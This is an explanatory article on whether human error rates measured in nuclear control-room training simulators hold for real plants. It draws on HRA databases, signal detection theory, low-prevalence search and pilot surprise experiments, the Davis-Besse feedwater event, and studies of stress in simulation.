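# Ecological validity of human error rates measured in simulators

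## How error rates are taken from control-room simulators

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying human errors that affect plant safety and estimating their probability. Its central quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make them, or an estimate of that ratio. Analysts use these probabilities in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often accidents happen. For nuclear power plants, the largest recent collections of data on crew errors come from training simulators, where licensed operators rehearse emergencies in a replica of a control room. Whether these error rates also hold in the plant depends on their ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in a test setting matches behaviour in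 the real setting it represents.

### The crew's part in an accident

In a pressurised water reactor, the water that cools the core runs at high pressure through thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils separate water outside them. If a tube breaks (a "steam generator tube rupture"), radioactive water leaks into the steam side. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 tasks that trainers at one type of plant set for a version of this event. An operator sees the alarms and reports them to the unit supervisor. The crew shuts the reactor down (a "trip") and starts safety injection, which pumps water into the cooling system. The supervisor opens the general emergency procedure, checks that the immediate actions are complete and, once the indications point to a broken tube, moves to the procedure for that accident. The crew then identifies the leaking steam generator,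 closes the valves around it, cools the reactor, and lowers the pressure until it is safe to stop the injection. The crew must lower the pressure within nine minutes of reaching the target temperature, before the damaged generator overfills or its relief valve opens.

A risk model of this accident branches wherever something can go right or wrong. Some branches depend on pumps and valves, others on whether the crew isolates the right steam generator in time, and both kinds need a probability. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, no risk assessment of this kind is complete or accurate without human reliability analysis. The model includes crew failures as "human failure events", in which the crew does not take the required action within the time available. Analysts usually start with pessimistic probabilities for these events, then study closely only the actions that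 still make a difference to the estimated risk.

### Where the data can come from

Severe accidents, unlike pump failures, are too rare to count. Jung, Park and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework of HRA Data Collection in Nuclear Power Plants*, call a simulator the only feasible way to observe how people behave in a nuclear emergency. Without such observations, they say, analysts mostly use expert judgement and generic figures from the 1970s and 1980s. Many still rely on a handbook whose first draft dates from the 1960s, because nobody has produced a sound replacement.

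*Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981), written at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, compared four possible sources of error rates. Routine event reports, which plants file after something has gone wrong, consist of checklists and free text and typically describe only the one decision judged to be the cause. Interviews after an incident provide much more detail because specialists can reconstruct what the operators knew and intended, but there are few incidents to study. Training simulators supply computer logs, the instructor's evaluation and a debriefing, and they cover normal running as well as faults. Research simulators allow more flexible recording, including operators thinking aloud and commenting on a replay of their own session, but the sessions are shorter and the control room may not match any real one.

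The Risø group expected numbers for risk prediction to come from event reports. In their view, simulators were for understanding how operators think, and they argued that a mistake is better described in words than scored. Later researchers took error rates from simulators instead, largely because calculating a rate requires a count of the opportunities for error as well as the errors. An event report records an error but leaves out the many occasions on which crews did the same task correctly. Boring, Whaley and colleagues (2007), in *Capturing Control Room Simulator Data With the HERA Database*, point out that routine, safe actions at plants leave few extensive records, whereas a simulator study can capture everything the crew does.

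### From a session to a rate

Most error rates from control-room simulators now come from two systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's SACADA and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX. Both use data from licensed crews' regular training in full-scope simulators, which are control-room replicas driven by a computer model of the whole plant.

According to the NRC, the American regulator, trainers usually script a session by modifying a scenario from the plant's existing bank. The crew responds to the simulated fault, then reviews its performance with the trainer. In SACADA, the plant's own staff record each training objective as satisfactory or not. In HuREX, outside analysts judge the performance from video, logs of every control the crew touched, and logs of the plant's temperatures, pressures and levels.

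*Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data* (Kim, 2020) gives the rule that HuREX analysts use to decide what counts as an error. The operator must have departed from the written procedure, and the departure must have led to something bad, such as a wrong valve position, a move to the wrong procedure or a faulty message to people outside the control room. A skipped step with no such consequence therefore counts as a success. Analysts then divide errors into errors of omission (leaving out a required action) and errors of commission (taking a wrong action), such as operating the wrong switch, turning the right one the wrong way or acting too early.

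The last step is to count the opportunities for error and divide the number of errors by that total. In a hypothetical case from Boring and colleagues, ten crews face a tube rupture, which the analysts have split into six main tasks, so there are 60 opportunities for error. One crew lowers the pressure too slowly. Another at first fails to stop the safety injection, then notices and recovers, but finishes well behind the rest. Two errors in 60 opportunities give a rate of 3.3% per task. For lowering the pressure alone, the rate is one in ten.

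Neither figure is yet the probability required for the risk model. The crew that recovered may have met the model's requirement despite its error, and the slow crew may have met it too if the time limit in the training script is tighter than the one in the model. Depending on those limits, the same ten sessions contain zero, one or two human failure events.

This difference between a slip on a step and a failure of the whole action is present in all the data. Kim reports that some errors on detailed steps had no effect on the larger task, that crews often corrected their errors later, and that operators in training were somewhat negligent about small steps with no direct bearing on safety. Analysts still count errors by step because this gives them far more observations. One Korean project took 44,585 data points from 168 sessions, about 265 per session, whereas recording only whether the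 crew dealt with the event would have given one per session.

If operators make no errors on a step, dividing errors by opportunities gives an error rate of zero, which is not credible. HuREX analysts therefore use a statistical estimate that stays above zero but falls as the number of error-free opportunities grows.

### A worked case

Kim and colleagues use real data to analyze a human failure event. In their scenario, the plant has lost all the water supply to its steam generators, so they can no longer remove heat from the core. As a last resort, the crew uses "feed and bleed", pumping water into the reactor's cooling system and opening valves to let it out again, which carries the heat away. One analysis divides this procedure into three critical tasks and uses the SACADA database for each.

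| Task | Failures | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the cooling function has been lost | 2 | 155 | 1.3% |
| Decide on the right procedure and follow it | 4 | 1,169 | 0.34% |
| Carry out the feed-and-bleed actions | 1 | 420 | 0.24% |

The crew succeeds only if all three tasks succeed. Multiplying the three chances of success and subtracting the product from one gives the probability of failure:

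1 − (1 − 0.0129) × (1 − 0.0034) × (1 − 0.0024) ≈ 0.019

The estimated failure rate for crews at feed and bleed is about 1.9%. This estimate is based on seven observed failures, and one more on the first task would have raised it to 2.5%.

The 1,169 opportunities include tasks other than feed and bleed, because crews rarely practise any one action that often. SACADA's analysts pool tasks that make the same kind of mental demand under similar conditions of workload, time and guidance, and assume that people are about equally reliable at all of them. The estimated error rate depends heavily on what counts as similar. A second team used the same three tasks but admitted only data from exactly matching conditions. Its rate for the deciding task was 5.3%, about fifteen times higher, and its total was 6.1%. A third team split feed and bleed into 11 tasks and estimated a total of 3.9%.

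HuREX also gives 3.9%, for a different reactor with a digital control room, but the calculation differs. The analysts add the failure probabilities of the individual steps, which total 7.8%, and halve the sum because the crew might catch its mistake at a later check in the procedure. The simulator data cover errors caught by the operators themselves or by colleagues, but not errors caught through a check written into the procedure. The factor of one half comes from an older rule of thumb, so a "simulator-based" probability can depend heavily on a number that was not observed in a simulator.

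### What ecological validity means

"Ecological validity" originally had a much narrower meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of the environment that the cue indicates, according to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. This definition does not refer to laboratories or realism. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer judging a stranger's age. The ecological validity of a cue such as wrinkles is how closely it tracks actual age. "Cue utilization" is how far the observer relies on the cue, and "achievement" is how well the judgement matches the true age. In a control room, the ecological validity of a falling water level would be how well it predicts a leak.

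Brunswik used the term "representative design" for the idea closer to what ecological validity means today. He noticed that psychologists sampled people carefully so that they could generalise to a population, but picked their test situations by hand. *Keep it real* describes his remedy, which was to sample situations too, in proportion to how often they occur in life. Over time, "ecological validity" came to cover this idea as well. By the textbook definition quoted in *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a study has high ecological validity if its conditions resemble the natural setting where the results will apply. The same paper breaks this into three requirements: representative participants, representative conditions, and a task that calls up similar mental processes. Training simulators do well on the first, since the participants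 are licensed crews, and fairly well on the physical side of the second. The doubt is mostly about the third. For an error rate, similar conditions matter only as a means of getting crews to behave as they would in a real control room.

Brunswik's narrow sense still has some use here, because the same alarm predicts different things in a simulator and at the plant. In a training session it very probably means a serious fault, because a trainer has introduced one. At the plant it may come from a faulty sensor or a minor upset.

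Physical fidelity is a property of the simulator's equipment and is not the same as ecological validity, though people often confuse the two. In *On the Use of Simulators to Gather Human Performance Data*, Abreu, Maturana and Martins (2023) describe the usual range of simulators, from full-scope replicas, through compact simulators that model the full plant but show simplified controls on a screen, to basic-principle simulators that run on a desktop computer. Better equipment removes one source of difference between the simulator and a real control room, but it does not expose operators to the dangers of a real emergency. Abreu and colleagues note that the absence of these dangers could change how operators respond.

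Reliability of measurement is a separate issue, which is whether a second analyst, given the same sessions, would arrive at the same number. The figures for feed and bleed range from 1.9% to 6.1%, so agreement cannot be assumed. Even if every analyst agreed on 1.9%, that would be the rate for crews in simulators, and the rate in the plant could still differ.

### The ratio between simulator and plant

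Let *p*(sim) and *p*(plant) be the probabilities of error on a task in the simulator and in the plant, with the same procedures, controls and fault. If the ratio *p*(plant) / *p*(sim) is one for every task, analysts can use simulator rates as they stand. If it is three for every task, they can correct the rates by multiplying them all by three. Even without that correction, the rates would rank the tasks in the right order, so analysts could still tell which error to address first.

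If the ratio of plant to simulator error rates varies between tasks, simulator data can rank the tasks in the wrong order. For example, if crews in the simulator fail at a diagnosis 0.2% of the time and at a valve operation 0.6% of the time, and the ratio is five for the diagnosis and one for the valve operation, the plant rates are 1.0% and 0.6%. Managers who relied on the simulator rates would spend money on the wrong problem. In HuREX, Kim and colleagues assume that the data come from the same operating environment as the event under analysis, and they say that where the environments differ, the analyst should estimate the difference in reliability and adjust for it. Their examples of environment are procedures and control interfaces, but a simulator and a plant are also different environments, and that difference applies to every data point.

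Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, observe that practitioners widely acknowledge this bias but have not addressed it systematically, and that SACADA's data collection makes no allowance for it. They offer a classification as a start. Environmental biases come from physical differences between the simulator and the control room:

- Context effects: any discrepancy between the two, such as software that reacts faster or slower than the plant would.
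- Technology bias: a special case of context effects, in which the equipment itself gets in the way, as when an image on a screen replaces a switch that the operator could feel.
- Simulator sickness: headaches, nausea or fatigue brought on by the simulator.

Motivational biases come from knowing that the situation is artificial:

- Hypervigilance: extra care, because someone is watching or because the crew expects an accident.
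- Cavalier behaviour: carelessness, because a bad outcome has no real consequences.
- Incentive effects: an artificial boost in vigilance from a reward for doing well.
- Prominent hypothesis bias: the expectation of one particular accident, which leads operators to look for signs of it and ignore signs against it.
- Policy response bias: acting as the observer or the rulebook would want, for instance by reading out every step that one might skip on an ordinary shift.

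Among the motivational biases, hypervigilance, incentives and policy response should all make the simulator's error rate too low, while cavalier behaviour should make it too high. A prominent hypothesis helps the crew if it is right and hurts them if it is wrong. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel, or to combine in the same proportions for a diagnosis as for a valve operation, so a constant ratio would be somewhat surprising.

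Shirley and Smidts drew their list from research on flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators, and have tested part of it, but only on student operators. For professional nuclear crews, the list gives possible effects of unknown size. It has no separate entry for practice, although a crew in a simulator may have rehearsed nearly the same accident before.

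## Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong

An operator can work at a plant for years without meeting a serious fault, but almost every training session includes a fault, and the crew knows this in advance. This expectation contributes to the hypervigilance that Shirley and Smidts describe.

Hotchkiss, Biddle and Fallacaro studied simulated operations in *Assessing the authenticity of the human simulation experience in anesthesiology* (2002). According to Shirley and Smidts's summary, the anaesthesia provider anticipated that something would go wrong in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. The 64% is presumably a minimum, since people can expect trouble without showing it. But Shirley and Smidts give no matching figure for real operations, and an anaesthetist treating a very sick patient may well anticipate trouble too. The results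 show that professionals bring expectations into a simulator, but not how much stronger these are than at work.

Most of the evidence on how expectation affects performance also comes from outside the nuclear industry, from studies of pilots and of people searching pictures on a screen. Applying it to control rooms requires some argument, starting with the theory.

### Why a rare fault is easier to miss

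Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how to decide from noisy evidence. For example, an operator watching a gauge sees readings that scatter around one average when the plant is healthy and around a higher one when there is a small leak. The two ranges overlap, so some readings could come from either condition. The operator's sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. The decision criterion is the reading above which the operator concludes that there is a fault. The operator misses a leak if the reading falls below the criterion, and raises a false alarm if the plant is healthy but the reading falls above it.

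Sensitivity depends on the gauge and on the operator's skill in reading it. The criterion is a choice, and a sensible operator makes it according to how often faults occur and what each kind of mistake costs. An ideal observer, meaning one who keeps the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, reports a fault when the reading is at least β times as probable with a fault as without one, where

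β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and *p* is the probability of a fault. If both sets of readings follow normal distributions with the same spread, this rule puts the criterion at

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*

standard deviations above the healthy average. The chance of a miss is then the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *c* − *d′*.

If *d′* = 3, costs are equal, and faults are as common as healthy readings, then β is 1, the criterion lies halfway between the two averages at 1.5, and the observer misses 6.7% of faults. If faults occur only 1% of the time, β is 99, the criterion rises to 3.03, and the observer misses 51% of faults, even though the gauge and the observer's eyesight haven't changed. False alarms drop from 6.7% to about 0.1%. Under these assumptions, the higher criterion is the best policy, because the observer is wrong on 0.6%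 of all readings, compared with 6.7% under the old criterion.

The assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad is unrealistic for a nuclear plant. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate for rare faults falls from 51% to 23%. If it is 99 times as bad, β returns to 1 and the miss rate to 6.7%, so the rarity of the fault has no effect. The table gives miss rates for three levels of sensitivity.

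| *d′* | Faults 50% of the time, equal costs | Faults 1% of the time, equal costs | Faults 1% of the time, a miss ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 7% | 51% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 8% |

Expectation can matter in a control room even though a missed accident is vastly worse than a false alarm. Its effect depends on what the operator does about the alarm. A second look at a gauge does no harm, so operators should take one on slight evidence whether or not they expect trouble. Tripping the reactor by mistake shuts down a power station, so an operator who does not expect an accident has good reason to wait for more evidence before doing it. Serious faults also occur in far fewer than 1% of readings. If they occur in one reading out of 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate is back at 23%.

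The table also gives reason to doubt that one correction factor could turn simulator rates into plant rates. With equal costs, lowering the observer's expectation from 50% to 1% multiplies the miss rate by 5.7 when *d′* is 2 and by 8.7 when it is 4. The ratio between the two settings varies even for this idealised observer, who changes only in expectation.

Unlike the ideal observer, a real crew sees more than one reading, so evidence of a continuing fault such as a leak builds up. If each new reading doubles the odds that the fault is real, an operator who starts from a probability of 1% needs seven more readings than one who starts from 50% to reach the same confidence. The delay is trivial if readings that informative arrive every second, but if they arrive once a minute, it is seven minutes, which might use up the time the risk model allows. So for a fault that sets off dozens of alarms,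 expectation should make little difference to whether the crew acts in time. The simulator is most likely to overstate the crew's performance on slow faults with ambiguous signs.

The right value of *p* for a simulator is unclear, because a crew may be almost certain that a fault will occur at some point in the session but much less sure that one will occur in any given minute.

### Rare targets in visual search

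Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity mostly with search tasks. The observer looks at a cluttered picture and reports whether it contains a target. The experimenter varies the share of pictures that contain one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people often miss targets that seldom appear, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one.

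Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that false alarms typically fall along with hits. Together, these drops suggest a stricter criterion, as the theory predicts. If boredom only made people see less well, they would be worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart, and one would expect more false alarms along with the extra misses. Observers also seem to give up sooner on pictures in which they have found nothing, which the simple single-gauge model leaves out.

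The largest data set comes from a game in which players search for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in 27% of cases. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Some of that gap may come from how the items looked, but it is large, and 0.15% is still far more often than a plant has a tube rupture.

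There is good reason to doubt that numbers like these carry over to control rooms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that observers adapt to rare targets by answering faster, and that many of the resulting misses are slips in which the observer has seen the target but has already pressed the button for "absent". When people were allowed to correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An alarm in a control room stays lit, and crews often go back and correct themselves, as Kim found in the Korean training data. So the part of the effect that comes from hasty answers should largely disappear there, but the stricter criterion would remain.

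Control rooms also have several people watching, but evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs of observers missed significantly fewer targets in simulated mammograms than single observers did. In a series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having two people search together was one of the measures that did not help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also reports that rewarding people for finding targets weakens the low-prevalence effect, which is consistent with the cost term in the formula for β.

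### Pilots who did and did not expect a stall

Search tasks test whether people detect a problem, but a crew must also respond correctly once it has noticed one. An experiment on airline pilots is closer to that situation. A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot recovers by pushing the nose down. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 working airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once with warning and once without. Half had the warned stall first, and the order made no significant difference.

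All the pilots first received a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average. Before the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilots it would happen when they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected one, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and a new part of the session, on illusions of motion, had begun. The experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, so that they looked away from the instruments, and then triggered the stall.

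The deception worked, as the pilots rated their surprise on a scale from 0 to 10 at an average of 8.4 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. Landman and colleagues used the simulator's logs to score four steps of the recovery.

| Step | Failed when expecting the stall | Failed when surprised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 1.6 |
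| Begin by pushing the nose down | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3.5 |
| Push down far enough and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1.5 |
| Use the trim control to help | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1.5 |

Across the four steps, the failure rate rose from 43% to 75% when pilots were surprised. No pilot did better, and 14 of the 20 did worse. For risk analysis, the ratio between the two failure rates at each step matters most. An analyst with only the left-hand column would call pushing the nose down by far the most reliable step, but under surprise pilots failed at it as often as at switching off the throttle. The ratios are rough with only 20 pilots, and some of the variation between them arises because a failure rate that starts at 50% cannot more than double. Even so, these data do not support using a single multiplier for all the steps.

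*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017), by the same group, offers a model to explain such results. People interpret what they see through a "frame", a mental picture of the current situation that comes with its own procedures. A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame. A surprised pilot has to notice that the current frame does not fit and find another before the learned procedure comes to mind, which takes effort. One pilot in the experiment said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. Others said the supposed change of phase had taken them out of "performance mode". A nuclear crew in a scored session presumably stays in that mode throughout.

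The experiment is a limited guide to nuclear crews. All 20 pilots recovered the aircraft without coming near a safety limit. In risk-model terms, the surprise caused many more errors on individual steps but no human failure events. Average response time, from the start of the disturbance to the first significant control input, rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but in the surprise condition the pilots were looking away from the instruments, which Landman and colleagues warn probably affected the timing. The pilots also had only a short practice, whereas licensed reactor operators rehearse emergencies for years. Landman and colleagues say the short practice left the pilots less than fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

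The surprise was mild, however. The pilots sat in a simulator, had practised stalls shortly before, and had been told to treat everything as real. They reported no significant difference in anxiety between the two stalls. A real emergency would add fear to surprise, and Landman and colleagues do not rule out that the combination is much worse. Their design has an advantage over some earlier work, such as a 2014 study in which Schroeder and colleagues watched surprised pilots struggle but had no expected stall for comparison.

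### Expecting the wrong accident

The effects of expectation described so far make a crew look better in the simulator than it would in the plant, but the prominent hypothesis bias can make it look worse. If a crew expects a tube rupture and the trainer has chosen a break in a steam pipe, the crew has to overcome its first diagnosis. Suppose the operators think a tube rupture is four times as likely as a pipe break, and then see a reading that is three times as probable with a pipe break. The odds still favour the tube rupture by four to three, so a crew that continued with the wrong procedure for a while would be reasoning correctly from mistaken starting odds.

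Search experiments show that general alertness does not prevent people from missing rare targets. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, observers looked for two kinds of target, one rarer than the other, while the total number stayed steady. They missed more of whichever kind was rarer. *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory model of how radiologists overlook things they were not asked to find, had people search for specific targets and for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific targets. When both kinds were equally common, people missed 23% and 9%, so the category targets were already harder to find and rarity increased the difficulty.

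People who have settled on a wrong diagnosis can be slow to drop it. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) tested 30 anaesthetists, from trainees to private practitioners, on a simulator that showed the patient and monitors on a screen. In the simulated emergencies, 63% of them stuck to a diagnosis or plan despite signs that did not fit it. The study did not test anaesthetists who were free of expectations, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from being in a simulator.

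Crews at a plant also have favourite hypotheses. Shirley and Smidts give the example of operators who have had trouble with their steam generators and are quick to suspect a tube rupture. Such hypotheses come from the history of the equipment, which is at least some guide to what will break next, whereas crews in a simulator are guessing what the trainer has picked this time. An analyst who pools sessions from several scenarios will therefore average over crews that guessed right and crews that guessed wrong.

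### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to keep the scenario secret. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes a series of experiments for the NRC in which operators did not know which events were coming. The experimenters told them to respond as they would in an operating plant and asked them not to discuss the events with other operators. Secrecy takes no simulator time and makes it harder for crews to prepare for a particular accident, but it doesn't stop them from expecting one. In the later experiments each crew faced four emergencies, and by the fourth they probably expected something to go wrong.

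A distractor task gives the crew something else to do when the fault arrives. In the anaesthesia study, the provider had to supervise a junior colleague, and according to Shirley and Smidts this reduced hypervigilance. For a control room they suggest a routine maintenance procedure, but trainers must choose one that does not disturb the plant conditions under study. A distractor also requires running time before the fault, perhaps a modest part of a session. It occupies the operator's attention but does not remove the expectation of a fault, so an operator who is busy with a pump test still knows that something is going to break. Landman and colleagues combined a distraction with a false belief about what would come next, so their results do not show the effect of distraction alone.

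Sessions in which nothing goes wrong directly reduce crews' expectation of a fault, and Shirley and Smidts recommend collecting data from them. These sessions also let an analyst use signal detection theory to separate a crew's sensitivity from its criterion. That requires the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate, and a crew can only raise a false alarm when there is no fault. If every session includes a fault, the analyst cannot tell whether a crew is good at detecting faults or just quick to report them. With both rates, the analyst could estimate *d′* and then calculate how often the same crew would miss a fault if faults were as rare as they are in a plant.

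If trainers put a fault in only one session out of ten, collecting the same amount of data takes ten times as many sessions. Shirley and Smidts cite an expected 560 scenarios a year for SACADA, of which 56 would contain a fault on this schedule. At the 1.3% error rate from the feed-and-bleed example, and with one opportunity for error in each of those 56 scenarios, analysts would see less than one failure a year on average. Faults would still be far more frequent than at a plant. Plants would also give up the training that the quiet sessions could have provided. Krois and Haas could run their experiments only because utilities let them share regular training sessions, on condition that they interfered as little as possible.

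Quiet time within a session is more practical. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* describes a 45-minute simulated operation with three incidents in the middle and uneventful periods at the beginning and end. That run occupied seven people besides the anaesthetist under study, so adding even a short quiet period takes a lot of staff time when many crews take part. Minor upsets and faulty instruments might work better than quiet periods. The search experiments suggest that people miss a kind of target more often when other kinds outnumber it, so a session full of small problems could make a serious accident less expected while still giving the crew useful practice. This would need testing, as nobody appears to have tried it as a way of correcting error rates.

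Unannounced events, like those Landman and colleagues used, produce real surprise for a few minutes of simulator time. They depend on deception, which becomes less effective with repetition. Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who had taken part in similar experiments, but the same nuclear crews return to the same simulator repeatedly, and a crew that had experienced one fake end to a session would distrust the next. The method suits an occasional experiment to measure the size of the effect, but would be hard to build into routine data collection.

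Another way to narrow the gap in alertness between the simulator and work is to make people more alert at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory raised the detection of rare targets. They inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches in which targets were rare. This also raised false alarms. Regular simulator training looks a little like such a burst, although the time between training and the next real emergency is far longer than any interval in a search experiment. Landman has proposed making pilots' training less predictable so that they cope better with surprises, and told PsyPost (2018) that her first results were very promising.

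Limited simulator time is best used on the first minutes of an event, because expectation matters most before the crew has accepted that something is wrong. Once the supervisor has opened the emergency procedure, a crew at the plant is as sure that it has an emergency as a crew in the simulator. In the feed-and-bleed case, crews have to notice the loss of cooling at this later stage, when the plant is already in obvious trouble, so the 1.3% error rate is probably less distorted by expectation than a rate for spotting a small leak on a quiet night shift.

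## Nothing real is at stake in a simulator

A second difference between a simulator and a plant lasts throughout the emergency. In a simulator, nobody can get hurt, no plant equipment can be damaged, and the trainer can restart the scenario.

Without fear of real consequences, crews may think more clearly and make fewer errors than they would in the plant, or they may take less care and make more, which is the cavalier behaviour on Shirley and Smidts's list. *Stress responses and experiences of surgical trainees in simulation-based training* quotes a trainee who says of a simple practice box that "there's nothing you can do wrong here", a feeling that could produce either effect.

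The lack of consequences may also change decisions. Some emergency actions protect the reactor but cost its owner a great deal of money. A crew may take them more readily in a simulator because they cost nothing there.

These effects should appear in different tasks. Fear should matter most when crews have to do something complicated under time pressure. Carelessness should mostly affect small steps, since Kim found that operators in training were somewhat negligent about them. Expense should affect only a few drastic decisions. If so, the ratio of plant to simulator error rates will again vary from task to task.

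### The loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes a real emergency in which pressure and expense may have affected the crew. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Valves on both main steam lines then closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the other main pump. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and without new water the steam generators at this type of plant can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

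An auxiliary system was designed to start automatically once the water level fell far enough. The operator decided to start it early, as he had been trained to do, and the shift supervisor agreed. The controls were five pairs of buttons at knee height on a panel behind the main console. With alarms sounding and colleagues talking loudly, the operator pressed the top pair instead of the fourth. The top pair was for leaking steam lines, so the system shut off the water to both steam generators. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but the valves did not reopen and both auxiliary pumps had meanwhile stopped after running too fast, so the plant had no feedwater.

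The investigators mostly blamed the panel for the operator pressing the wrong buttons. They thought the error would probably not have happened if the designers had labelled and placed the buttons properly. The company had told the NRC in January that the buttons needed improvement. The operator had never used them before, and the simulator he trained on did not include that system. He might well have made the same error in a calm exercise on an exact replica, and we cannot tell from a single case how much stress contributed.

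The crew could still use feed and bleed, the last resort in the worked case above. The plant's procedure required it once both steam generators were dry and no feedwater was available, which happened at about 1:49. One operator twice suggested it to the shift supervisor, and the operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it unless an auxiliary pump was delivering water within a minute. The supervisor waited. Feed and bleed would have released radioactive coolant into the containment building and closed the plant for days of cleaning, and the supervisor later called it "a pretty drastic step". A small startup pump began to supply water at about 1:51, the auxiliary pumps followed within a few minutes, and the reactor suffered no major damage.

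Expense was only one reason for the delay. The supervisor correctly believed that feedwater was about to return, and the operators and plant management thought they had 30 minutes before they would need to act to keep the core covered. Nobody in the control room fully realised that the steam generators were dry. The procedure set the limit at a water level of eight inches, which the crew had to read from a gauge running from 0 to 250, and the computer display that could have shown the trend was out of order. Still, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission team warned that operators at other plants might be reluctant too.

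A good simulator could have reproduced much of this event, including the failed pumps, the alarms, the poor gauge and, in an exact replica, the badly placed buttons, but not the cost of the cleanup. If feedwater had a 90% chance of returning in the next few minutes, waiting would save 90% of the cleanup cost on average. If core damage would cost 1,000 times as much as the cleanup, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of core damage by less than 0.09 percentage points. In a simulator the cleanup is free, so operators gain nothing by waiting, however small the added risk.

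A crew could therefore start feed and bleed promptly in every training session and still hesitate in the plant. The Davis-Besse supervisor said simulator training had given him confidence in the method. The SACADA failure rate for the deciding task in the worked case comes entirely from sessions in which no production was lost through the crew's choice. The delay at Davis-Besse lasted only minutes and would not count as a human failure event if the 30-minute estimate was right, but the same hesitation could have counted as one if less time had been available.

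Real stakes may also have affected the people outside the control room, whose work a control-room simulator does not cover. The assistant shift supervisor prepared the startup pump in about four minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in a walk-through. An equipment operator who was afraid of damaging something turned a steam valve's handwheel too gently to open the valve. Inexperience also contributed, because the monthly test of that equipment used steam at about a quarter of the pressure he faced.

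### Stress in simulated and real work

If simulators don't cause the fear that real work does, people's physical responses might differ between the two. Aviation researchers have used the variation in pilots' heartbeats to judge how realistic a flight simulator is, and medical researchers have made similar measurements in operating theatres.

Baker, Bhalla and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure*, studied eight trainee anaesthetists. Each trainee rapidly anaesthetised and passed a breathing tube into the windpipe of an emergency patient and a computer-controlled mannequin, in either order. The researchers measured stress by the ratio of slow to fast variations in the time between heartbeats. In the theatre, this ratio rose from an average of 2.97 at rest to 7.74 around the insertion of the tube. In the simulator it did not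 rise significantly, but it started higher, so the averages over the whole procedure did not differ significantly. The trainees' own ratings of their anxiety did not differ significantly either.

The simulator seems to have produced stress at the wrong time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the trainees were apprehensive beforehand because they did not know what scenario they would face and may have expected something to go wrong. With a real patient, stress peaked at the step where a mistake could do harm. The finding is fragile because the study had only eight trainees and the difference in pattern was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). Dias and Neto found in 2016 that simulation may produce much the same acute stress as real emergency work.

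Baker and colleagues did not compare the trainees' performance in the two settings. A consultant filled in an assessment form each time, but only to confirm that the procedure had taken place. Oriot, Trigolet and Kessler (2020), in *Stress*, studied the performance of trainee doctors who carried out lumbar punctures on simulators and on patients. They concluded that scores and success rates in simulation were not enough to predict success with patients, and that differences in stress might be part of the reason.

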